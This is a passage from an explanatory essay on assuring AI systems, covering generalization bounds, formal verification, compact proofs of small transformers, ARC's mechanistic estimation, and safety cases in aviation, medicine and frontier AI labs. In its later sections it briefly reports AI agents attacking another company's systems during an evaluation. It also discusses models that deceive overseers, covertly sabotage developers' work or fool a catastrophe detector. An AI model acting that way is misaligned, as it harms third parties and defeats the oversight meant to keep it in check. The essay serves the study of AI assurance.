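In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that crude counting is not the only problem. They trained a network of this size on 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object, after replacing every label with a random one. The network learned all the random labels but was right on only about 10% of new photographs, which is chance. With the true labels, it also learned the whole training set, but it was right on 86% to 89% of new photographs. A bound on the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new photographs must be the same in both cases if it depends only on the family of networks and the number of examples. Since it must allow for the gap of about 90 percentage points with random labels, it cannot show that the gap with true labels will be small.

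A useful bound therefore has to depend on what the network learned. One way to get such a bound is to compress the trained network and replace ln *M* in the formula with *L* ln 2, where *L* is the length of the compressed description in bits. Random labels contain no pattern, so describing a network that has memorised 50,000 of them takes about 166,000 bits, and the bound is still vacuous. If 5,000 bits were enough to describe a network that learned the true labels, the gap would be at most 19 percentage points.

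*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) used compression to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, the largest of which had nearly a billion parameters. It also reports that larger models were more compressible and had better bounds. But *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) points out that such extreme compression leaves a model that writes poor text. Its own method allows less severe compression because it counts individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a model predicts, as data points instead of whole documents.

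Suppose a compressed model takes up 140 billion bits and its training text has 2 trillion tokens in 2 billion documents. With losses on a scale from 0 to 1, the simple formula gives a gap of up to 4.9 if *m* is the number of documents, but only 0.16 if *m* is the number of tokens. The formula does not strictly apply to tokens, because each one depends on those before it. The researchers therefore used the mathematics of martingales, which covers sequences whose next step averages zero given everything before it. Their bounds were non-vacuous for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and was in practical use.

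*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) offers a reason the generalization gap shrinks as models grow. Its bound depends on the number of parameters per token, how much the loss varies from token to token, and how much rounding a model's parameters hurts its performance. The number of parameters per token stays roughly constant when developers balance model size against the amount of training text, as they did for Chinchilla. The other two quantities fall as models grow.

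These bounds are a great improvement on 1,900%, but they guarantee little that would matter to a hospital. They cover the average loss on text like the training text, and a held-out test usually gives a tighter figure with less work. Compression also shows that a network has found regularities, but not which ones. A model that treats asthma as a sign of safety may be just as compressible as one that does not.

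### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification proves properties of a particular trained network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, took inputs such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. For most of the networks, they proved that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed, the network will not classify the situation as free of conflict. The proof covers every combination of values within those ranges, which are far too many to test individually.

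A verifier, the program that searches for such a proof, works with ranges of numbers instead of single inputs. Suppose an input *x* lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each pass *x* on unchanged, and the output is the first neuron's value minus the second's. The output is always 0. But a verifier that records only that each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1 can only bound the output between −1 and 1, because it doesn't record that the two values are always equal. Handling *x* from 0 to 0.5 and *x* from 0.5 to 1 separately narrows the bounds to −0.5 and 0.5. Smaller pieces narrow them further, but with many inputs the number of pieces quickly becomes unmanageable.

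Researchers who verify image networks usually prove local robustness, which means that the network's answer for a given image stays the same for every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount. A hospital could in principle obtain such a proof for each of a thousand stored mammograms, but it would have no proof about the next patient's scan and would not know whether the original answers were right. The annual competition for verifiers has included an image network with 138 million parameters, though the changes allowed were tiny. Leading language models are far larger, and it is harder to define which changes to a sentence count as small.

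### The largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove a claim about a model's accuracy over all its inputs. They trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They repeated the training from 151 random starting points to check that their results did not depend on a particular one.

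There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible lists. A computer can run the model on all of them and count the right answers. If every list is equally likely, this proves an average accuracy of 99.92% across the 151 models. The method takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and doesn't require any understanding of the model.

The researchers then worked out how the model does the task. It has one attention head, a component that gives each number in the list a weight. The weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number. In the list 12, 7, 40, 38, the 40 gets about 92% of the weight and the 38 nearly all the rest. The head copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so 40 scores highest. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers removed the part of the attention calculation that responds to order, so the order of the list hardly matters. Copying is less reliable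 for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about one list in 7,000.

Part of this account is enough for a much shorter proof. Gross and colleagues showed that a network of this design must get a list right if it gets certain simpler lists right. Each simpler list contains at most three different numbers from the original: the largest, the last and one other. For the list above, the simpler lists combine 40 and 38 with either 12 or 7. Checking combinations of three numbers takes far less work than checking every list of four, and the computer can also calculate shared parts of the network once and store the results. But if the model fails on one of the simpler lists, the original list counts as a failure in the proof, even though the model may get it right. This lowers the guaranteed accuracy to 95.3%.

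To shorten the proof further, the researchers avoided checking every combination of three numbers. The head gives little weight to a number far below the largest, so they grouped such numbers together and assumed the most harmful one. They also took the worst case for different parts of the network separately, which loses information, just as ignoring that two neurons always agree would. To recover some of this information, they moved the average effect of a shared number from one part of the calculation to the other before taking the two worst cases. Without this step, the best-known of these proofs would guarantee only 35% instead of 70%.

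| What the proof uses | Operations | Numbers left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No account of the model | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 2³⁰ (a billion) | 99.92% |
| The network's separate paths and the unimportance of order | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 2¹⁴ (16,000) | 95.3% |
| Also the greater weight on larger numbers | 2²¹ (2 million) | 2¹³ (8,000) | 70.2% |

The third column shows how many values someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming the proof's account of its structure is right. With no account, these values are the 64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ lists.

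A guarantee can therefore exist without an explanation when a computer can check every input. A computer can't do this for mammograms, since even a grey image of 10 by 10 pixels with 256 shades has about 10²⁴¹ possible versions. Using an explanation made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by under 5 percentage points. Using more of the explanation made the proof another 16 times shorter but lowered the guaranteed accuracy by a further 25 points.

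Gross and colleagues proved that their calculation gives a true lower bound for any network of this design, whatever its weights. If they had misunderstood the model, the bound would have been low but still true. Durán and Jongsma's regress does not arise, because nobody has to trust the explanation before accepting the bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since more accurate explanations should give tighter bounds and simpler ones should give shorter proofs.

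### Worst cases that add up

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation leaves out parts of the network. Researchers often test an explanation by removing those parts, for instance by setting them to zero, and checking whether the network still works. Someone writing a proof cannot assume that the omitted parts are harmless, and has to suppose that they take whatever values would do the most damage.

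This caution weakens the guarantee more as the number of unexplained parts grows. Suppose each of a hundred unexplained parts shifts the output up or down by 1. If the shifts are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 10. A proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless someone can show why the shifts do not all go the same way.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a one-layer model. The table of attention weights is the product of several smaller tables, and a single rising scale approximates the whole product very well. But when they approximated the smaller tables separately and assumed the errors combined as badly as possible, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound was useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If they are right, the problem will be worse in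 networks with many layers, and better interpretability research will not necessarily solve it.

Later studies have extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examines networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as ways of rearranging a list. Earlier researchers had claimed to understand these networks, but the new study found internal structure they had missed. It gives bounds for a large fraction of the networks, and many of those without bounds did not fit the explanation. The lack of a bound therefore often showed that the explanation did not apply to a network, which a good test score would not have revealed.

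*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) deals with networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Other researchers had described the overall procedure but left one component, a block of ordinary neurons, unexplained. The study explains the block's computation as a form of numerical integration and supports the explanation with a formal proof. Both studies concern tasks that people can define exactly and program by hand in a few lines.

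### Estimates in place of proofs

ARC, which helped to fund the work of Gross and colleagues, wants to drop the worst-case assumption. Its researchers try to calculate a network's behaviour from its weights, treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason why they are related. For the hundred shifts above, they would estimate a total of about 10. Such an estimate is unproven and may be wrong, but many small errors alone do not make it useless.

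The main purpose of deriving guarantees from a mechanism is to estimate the chance of failures too rare to appear in tests. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, its probability is one in 10¹⁸. Nobody could run enough tests to measure that directly, but a few million would give rough estimates of the three separate probabilities. The calculation depends heavily on independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

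The group calls its estimates "mechanistic" but has no precise definition of the word. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, describes a rule of never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. If a network gives the same answer to a hundred random questions, a tester will conclude that it usually gives that answer. Under Winer's rule, the hundred answers are evidence about those hundred questions only, and any further conclusion must be justified by the network's structure. The rule guards against being misled by a network's good behaviour in tests.

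ARC does not expect people to understand these reasons. The explanation would be a mathematical object that an algorithm would use to calculate the estimate, and it might be as large and incomprehensible as the network. It could still pass Woodward's test if the algorithm correctly calculated what would happen under changed conditions. But it would not help a radiologist notice a fault that nobody had thought to ask about, and Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted explanations mainly to help people notice such faults.

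The researchers compare an estimate with random sampling, the usual method of running a network on many inputs and averaging the results. They conjecture that for every type of network, someone with the right explanation can do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. They expect to do much better for trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, confirmed part of this for simple networks with random weights. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next.) Starting from random inputs that follow a bell curve, the researchers calculated each first-layer neuron's average value, how much it varies and how pairs of neurons vary together. They repeated this for each later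 layer through to the output. For greater accuracy, they also tracked how groups of three or four neurons vary together.

A version of the method provably needs less computation than sampling, by a factor equal to the number of neurons in a layer, if the layers are wide enough and the target error is small enough. The proof covers networks in which each neuron applies a polynomial to its input, but experiments on more common networks gave similar results. With 256 neurons per layer and the same amount of computation, the best versions were around 1,000 times more accurate than sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more accurate in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

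The results for rare events are more striking. The researchers estimated how often an output would exceed a threshold and compared their method with 5,695 sampled runs, which took about the same computation. For events rarer than one in 5,695, a sample of that size is worse than guessing zero. The new method's typical error was less than 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, and it beat every other method they tried until events were almost a hundred times rarer than that.

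However, these networks are untrained, and the researchers have good guarantees only for random weights. When they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the process worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that are competitive with sampling on several mathematical problems, which are also random. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve on its estimates for random networks.

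Trained networks are harder because training creates the kind of relations that the method assumes are absent. Winer admits that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding and using such structure. Studying a finished network would also be hopeless if its weights could hide its workings completely. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled this thoroughly, so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore plans to watch the structure form during training.

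*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a researcher who left the group in January 2025, raises another difficulty. Any explanation of a model must accept some facts without deriving them. For example, a language model learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and the only explanation is that the pattern is in the training text. But if an explanation of the model also accepts "the model behaves well when people ask it to" without deriving it, it will not reveal whether the model is deceiving them.

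In a 2026 reply on the same page, ARC accepts facts about the data without a derivation, but not facts about the network's own computation. It also prefers the accepted facts to be simple, which counts against assuming that "the model always behaves well", since that claim is about as complicated as the model itself. These criteria make it clearer than before which facts need a derivation, but nobody has yet tried them on a trained language model. In *Returning to ARC*, the group's executive director thinks it very likely that every regularity in a network's behaviour has an explanation. He puts the chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network at below 50%, and the chance that the group will achieve its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

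### Guarantees about the surroundings

A theorem about a network's outputs does not show what will happen when someone acts on them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose guarantees that cover the consequences as well. Their approach has three parts, which a drug pump in an intensive-care ward can illustrate:

- *A safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable. For the pump, it might require the amount of drug in the patient's blood to stay below a certain level.
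- *A world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Here it would contain equations for how quickly patients' bodies clear the drug, with ranges wide enough for different weights and kidney conditions.
- *A verifier* provides a proof or comparable assurance that the system meets the specification according to the world model. It may instead give an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

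The world model only has to describe the effects that matter to the specification, but it must cover all of them. Where the truth is uncertain, it should err on the side of caution.

This approach may not require anyone to explain a network, because an opaque network could choose the dose while a simple program blocked any command that the verifier had not proved safe. The hospital would instead need an account of the pump and the patient. The world model would also make part of the guarantee easier to check. Nobody could list every way a hospital has to resemble the mammography trial, but the pump's designers would have to write down the conditions they thought relevant, and a nurse could check whether a patient's weight was in range.

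### Theorems and the world

The philosopher James Fetzer attacked the idea of proving programs correct in his 1988 article *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm, which is a piece of mathematics, but not about a program running on a computer, which is a physical process, because they can only learn by observation whether the chips and other software behave as the mathematics requires. Ten computer scientists signed a letter condemning the journal for publishing the article.

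Neural network verification has since provided an example of Fetzer's point. Many verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round numbers. In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used this rounding to find inputs that violated properties a verifier had apparently proved. Gross and colleagues dealt with rounding separately in their proofs, which removes this gap but not the general problem Fetzer raised.

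The world model can also be wrong. A correct proof that the Tacoma Narrows Bridge could bear the wind's steady push would not have saved the bridge from flutter. Similarly, if the world model left out medicines that slow the drug's clearance, a proof about the drug pump would not protect a patient who was taking one.

Supporters can reply that a proof can be worth having even if it leaves some risks. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues used random code to test C compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, and found bugs in every one they tried. The developers of one compiler, CompCert, had proved most of it correct. The tests exposed wrong translations in its unverified parts, but about six years of computer time revealed none in the verified parts. Fetzer was right that the proof did not cover the whole system, but the parts it covered were very reliable, and testers could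 use its limits to decide where else to look. Designers of an AI system can also test a world model's assumptions, widen its ranges and have the system stop when measurements fall outside them.

A harder objection to answer is that many requirements are hard to state formally. Anyone can define the largest of four numbers exactly, but nobody can write a formula that identifies the mammograms of women with cancer. If someone could, the hospital would not need a trained network. Doshi-Velez and Kim's bank likewise cannot write a formula for fairness.

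One reply is that people can specify part of what they want. They can set a maximum dose without a complete definition of good medicine, and the proofs about ACAS Xu are useful even though they do not define good flying. Specifying only part works best where people can recognise the main dangers in advance.

Another reply, suggested by ARC, is to train a second model as a catastrophe detector, which would mark each of another system's outputs as catastrophic or not. The detector is a program, so a statement about how often it flags an output is precise enough for a mathematical proof. But a cleverer system might fool the detector, and the theorem would then describe the detector's classifications rather than real catastrophes. For the scan reader, a hospital could train a detector on the records of women who later developed cancer. The hospital would still have to measure how often the detector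 agreed with biopsies on patients like its own.

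## The view that assurance is an argument built from several kinds of evidence

A hospital that relied on a catastrophe detector would need both measurements on patients and a proof about the program. Safety engineers hold that no test, proof or explanation is enough by itself to justify using a system. Someone has to write down how the evidence together supports a claim about a particular system in particular operating conditions.

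Engineers call such a document an assurance case, or a safety case when the claim is safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, wanted each operator to find the hazards on its own platform and show that it had controlled them, instead of only following general rules.

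European railways also use safety cases. Delseny and colleagues list three ways a railway can argue that a risk is acceptable. It can follow a recognised code of practice, show that the new system is at least as safe as a similar existing one, or analyse the risk directly. An independent assessor then examines the case. The MASAI researchers also argued by comparison with the existing method.

### An assurance case for the scan reader

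In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin pointed out that people outside mathematics seldom argue by strict deduction. They make a claim, offer facts to support it and, if someone challenges them, explain why facts of that kind support such a claim. They may also admit exceptions. Safety engineers adopted this pattern. An assurance case contains a claim, the evidence for it, an argument that connects the two, the assumptions behind the argument, and rebuttals, which are reasons the argument might fail. Engineers often draw the case as a diagram of linked boxes.

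A short case for a hospital that wants to use Transpara could begin like this:

> We claim that the rate of interval cancers in our screening programme with Transpara 1.7.0 will be at most 1.2 times the rate under double reading without AI. We argue that the method will meet this margin because it did so in the MASAI trial, and our programme resembles the trial in the respects that affect the result. We assume that we will continue to invite women of similar ages at least every two years, and that a radiologist will read every examination.

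The hospital then has to support each part of the argument:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What it rests on | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method met the margin in Sweden | The trial's confidence interval, with an upper limit of 1.18 | Performance data | The trial's result was lucky |
| The software is as accurate on our images as on Swedish ones | A test on stored mammograms from women whose later diagnoses we know | Performance data | We have replaced our X-ray machines since then |
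| The scores do not depend on anything peculiar to the trial's images | Experiments that change labels, borders and machine settings | Understanding | Nobody thought to change the feature that matters |
| Our radiologists will use the scores as the Swedish ones did | A trial period, and knowledge of how people respond to automated advice | Performance data and understanding | They may read less carefully when the software gives a low score |
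| We have the software that the researchers tested | Version records and the company's procedures for releasing updates | How the system was made | An update may arrive unannounced |

The hospital can respond to a rebuttal by adding evidence, narrowing the claim, or openly accepting the risk. If it has new X-ray machines, for example, it can test the software on their images or use the software only with the old machines. The kinds of evidence in an assurance case overlap with Durán's reliability indicators, but the case also has to show how each piece of evidence bears on the claim.

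The third supporting claim is the hardest to establish. Experiments on particular features cannot show that the hospital resembles the trial in every way that matters, but they provide evidence for part of what would otherwise be assumed.

The hospital might also promise to monitor the results, but this would be a weak safeguard. If it screened 10,000 women a year, double reading would leave about 18 interval cancers at the Swedish rate. A 20% increase would raise that to about 21, but the number commonly varies by about four in either direction by chance. Some of those cancers would also take two years to appear. The hospital could learn something sooner by tracking the share of examinations that score 10, because a machine that altered the scores would probably change that share within weeks, though a steady share would not show that the scores were right.

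### Why aviation certifies the process

Aviation regulators rely heavily on evidence about how developers made a system. Under the rules for large aeroplanes, a failure that could destroy the aircraft must have an expected rate below about one per billion flight hours. For hardware, engineers can estimate this rate from the failure rates of individual parts and the number of backups. Software fails when a situation arises that its developers handled wrongly, rather than by wearing out, so every backup running the same program will fail in the same way.

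Regulators therefore accept a disciplined development process as evidence that few such mistakes remain. Delseny and colleagues call this process-based certification. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and assign each a level based on how serious its failure would be, from E (no effect on safety) to A (catastrophic). The main software standard, DO-178C, sets 26 objectives for level D and 71 for level A.

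Many of the objectives concern tracing. Developers divide each requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code for them. For example, a requirement to warn pilots who descend below 500 feet with the landing gear up leads to a line of code that compares the altitude with 500. Reviewers check that every requirement has code and that every piece of code serves a requirement. Testers derive tests from the requirements and record which lines run. If a line never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

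Tracing also gives the developers an explanation by Woodward's standard. If the warning sounds at the wrong time, they can find the line responsible and work out what would happen if they changed it.

A neural network breaks this chain in several places. The program that runs it may have only a few hundred lines, most of which multiply and add numbers. Those lines trace to a requirement to calculate the network's output, but the behaviour depends on millions of parameters, and nobody can say which requirement a particular parameter serves. Processing a single image may run nearly every line, so recording which lines have run shows very little. The chain also lacks a complete requirement at the top, because nobody can fully describe what a runway looks like to a camera. Existing standards also have no objectives for collecting data or training a model.

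Delseny and colleagues looked for precedents among the opaque parts that regulators already accept. Modern microprocessors are so complex that aircraft engineers treat them partly as black boxes. They trust a processor because it has run for years in phones and household appliances, its maker publishes the known faults, and new faults turn up less and less often. A precise list of instructions also defines the operations it can perform. A network trained for one task on one aircraft has no such history, and its inputs vary much more.

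Another option is to certify a product by its properties, whatever process produced it. In 2016 the US Federal Aviation Administration began work on three such properties:

- *Intent.* The functions that the developers defined are the right ones.
- *Correctness.* The product carries out those functions under foreseeable conditions.
- *Innocuity.* Anything else in the product has no unacceptable effect on safety.

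Innocuity would be especially hard to show for a trained network. A network that reads scans might have learned to respond to labels in the margin, which nobody asked it to do, and its developers would have to discover this behavior before they could show that it was harmless. Delseny and colleagues also warn that it is hard to prove that any set of properties covers everything certification is meant to achieve.

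### Learning assurance and explainability in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed extending a disciplined process to cover data and training, an approach its March 2024 concept paper calls "learning assurance". Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the trained part performs at a specified level, and that it copes with new and abnormal inputs. Much of the evidence concerns the training data, because developers must also define the conditions in which the trained part will work and show that the data represent them.

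EASA treats explainability separately and defines it as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, in the right detail and at the right time, on how an application produces its results. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need to know how inputs affect outputs, where the model performs poorly and whether the data have biased it. Pilots and air traffic controllers need enough information to anticipate what the system will do and to understand its decisions, and a pilot may have only seconds to use it, compared with the months an investigator may have.

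Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. A pilot might still not know when to overrule a network that had passed every test, and displaying clear reasons would not make an inaccurate network safe. EASA also accepts that developers may not always be able to "open the 'AI black box'" far enough to meet all its objectives. They may then have to reduce the remaining risk by other means.

Under the concept paper, EASA will initially not accept supervised-learning models at the two most critical levels, A and B. For unsupervised learning, where the examples come without right answers, it will accept only level D. EASA gives limited experience as a reason and admits that it does not yet have ways to meet some of the harder objectives.

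The rules are not yet final. On 10 November 2025 EASA published detailed specifications for trustworthy AI as a proposal. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to the regulations for each part of aviation. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (a method in which a system learns from rewards) and automation without a human operator present. Comments closed on 12 August. In September EASA (2026) still described both documents as proposals in a status paper it presented to aviation regulators.

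Developers also have to work out many of the methods themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators have given no guidelines on which tools and methods to use. It identifies tracing from the system's operating conditions down to the network as a key remaining difficulty. EASA has replaced the old chain from requirement to code with a new one, but engineers are still learning how to build it.

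### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts more weight on performance. Companies usually bring image-reading software to market by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, meaning it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. They test it on images with known diagnoses, and some also compare how well radiologists read with and without it. The FDA asks for information about the algorithm, the data and the company's quality controls, but it does not require anyone to explain how a network reaches a particular score. In this respect its approach is close to London's.

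FDA guidance from December 2024 also lets a company submit a plan that describes the updates it intends to make and the tests each one must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those updates without a new application. Regulators must judge in advance whether the tests would catch a harmful change, but they do not have to decide whether the old and new networks are "the same".

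The FDA has recommended an explicit assurance case for one type of device, the infusion pump, which delivers drugs and fluids to patients. Between 2005 and 2009 it received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps. The causes included software errors, confusing controls and mechanical faults. In its 2014 guidance, the agency asked manufacturers to argue from evidence that they had dealt with the hazards of the whole device.

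The EU AI Act sets separate duties for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13, on transparency, requires providers to design a system so that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, limits and accuracy, but the instructions need to include information for explaining the output only "where applicable". Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, including resilience to errors and deliberate manipulation.

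A company could meet much of Article 13 with a good manual. A hospital that knows which patients a scan-reading system is meant for and how often it errs can use its scores more sensibly, even if nobody can explain what in an image produced them. The Act therefore separates transparency from performance without clearly requiring an explanation of the kind Woodward describes. How much explanation people need to "interpret" an output is debatable.

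High-risk systems do not yet have to meet either duty. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed both duties. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. In aviation, the Act's requirements take effect through aviation law instead, and EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to them.

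### Safety cases for the largest models

Developers of the largest AI models have begun to borrow the method. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggested four arguments a developer might make: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model would behave well even if it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. These arguments need very different evidence. Tests of a model's abilities can support the first, but they do little to show that a capable model will behave well.

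Google DeepMind's safety framework provides for reviewing a safety case before releasing a model that has reached certain levels of dangerous capability. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of its models sabotaging people's work in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. One use of a written argument is that a reviewer can accept the conclusion and still point to a weak step.

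OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run for a frontier model. Waiting until release may be too late, since in July OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

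The evidence would include reviews of the training data, records of how models behaved, and attempts to breach the barriers that contain them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the September guidelines did not cover deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process already in place. It required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before public release.

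OpenAI also brought in four outside organisations to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, agreed to assess four claims about whether models might covertly work against their developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, lists them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- *Training did not reward such behaviour.* This rests mostly on how OpenAI made the models.
- *Strong tests do not bring it out.* This rests on performance data.
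- *Models have not attempted it when employees used them.* This also rests on performance data, from real use.
- *People would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.* This needs some understanding of how the models' reasoning relates to their actions.

Another of the four organisations, Goodfire, will study the models' internal workings. This mix of evidence resembles the case for the scan reader, but the argument is harder to complete because the hospital can compare its results with a trial's and count cancers, whereas OpenAI needs to show that something has not happened and will not happen, in a range of uses that grows with each model's abilities. Mowshowitz also objects that the assessors have less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised, which limits how well they can check the claims.

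OpenAI has since suggested that developers agree on shared capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not settle where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass it. Until developers agree on these points, a reviewer cannot tell how strong a safety case must be.

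### Arguments that confirm a decision

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably escaped and touched a very hot pipe. The year before, BAE Systems (the manufacturer) and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod, which was supposed to identify this kind of hazard.

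In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the disaster for the government, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over thirty years, and they treated the work largely as paperwork. When BAE Systems handed over its part, about 40% of the hazards were still "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The engineer Nancy Leveson has since argued that safety cases invite this failure, because people asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. She would ask them to look for ways it is unsafe.

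OpenAI's guidelines include a response to this problem. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, from the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team must look for gaps in each safety case, estimate the risk separately, and present both in a dissent report. The team responsible for the training must answer the report. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

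These steps should help, but the dissenter and the leaders all work for the company that wants to train the model. Even an outside reviewer may not be enough. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave criticised QinetiQ for approving the work without checking it properly. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reported that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in 2026 and blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. He thought the rush from launch to launch left too little time for care. A dissent report written in two days before a launch would be rushed in the same way.

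Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written with the people who operate the aircraft. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would not start by assuming the aircraft was safe. Defenders can add that he found the errors because the Nimrod team had written down its reasoning, and that he would have had less to check if managers had approved the aircraft on general confidence alone. This is a fair defence of writing the argument down, but the safety case only helped investigators after the crash and did not protect the crew. Nobody has compared similar projects with and without safety cases as carefully as MASAI compared ways of reading mammograms.

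### Weak evidence added together

Even an honest author may expect too much from a lot of evidence. Suppose a reviewer thinks a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and the system then passes a test that safe systems pass three times as often as unsafe ones. The odds that it is safe are now three to one, a probability of 75%. Two more independent, equally strong pieces of evidence would raise the odds to 27 to one, or about 96%.

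If all the evidence came from the same hospital's images, however, a fault in those images could undermine every piece. In the extreme case, the second and third pieces would only repeat the first, and the probability would stay at 75%. Any amount of evidence that is equally common for safe and unsafe systems also leaves the probability unchanged.

An argument with many necessary steps can also be much less certain than any one of them. If the case for the scan reader needs all five supporting claims, and each has a 90% chance of being true independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. Someone who sees five well-supported claims may easily be more confident than that.

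In 2007 the software researchers Bev Littlewood and David Wright modelled a case that combined testing with a check of the program against its specification. They found that good results from one source could sometimes make the overall claim less credible. For instance, a very long run of tests without a failure may be a sign that the testers' method of recognising failures does not work.

Supporters of assurance cases reply that these are reasons to set out the argument. A reviewer who can see that two tests used the same images will not count them as independent, and can ask for evidence that would fail for different reasons. For the scan reader, a hospital could combine a test on new images with an experiment that swaps the labels, as DeGrave and colleagues did for COVID-19 networks. A proof about part of the software would be a third kind of evidence.

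The reply works only if reviewers are willing to conclude that the evidence is too weak. They can then reject the system or approve it for a less demanding use, as EASA does when it keeps trained networks out of an aircraft's most critical functions.

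## How rare a failure testing can rule out

No feasible test could show that a trained network meets the aviation limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, because it would require too much testing. This would be true even if every test case came from exactly the conditions in which people will use the network, as the calculations below assume.

### Average accuracy

Average accuracy is much easier to measure than rare failures. Suppose a model answers *n* test cases that its developers drew at random, independently of one another. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits the chance that the test score differs from the model's true accuracy by δ or more:

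> chance of an error of δ or more ≤ 2*e*^(−2*n*δ²)

For 95% confidence, the developers set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for δ:

> δ = √(ln 40 / (2*n*))

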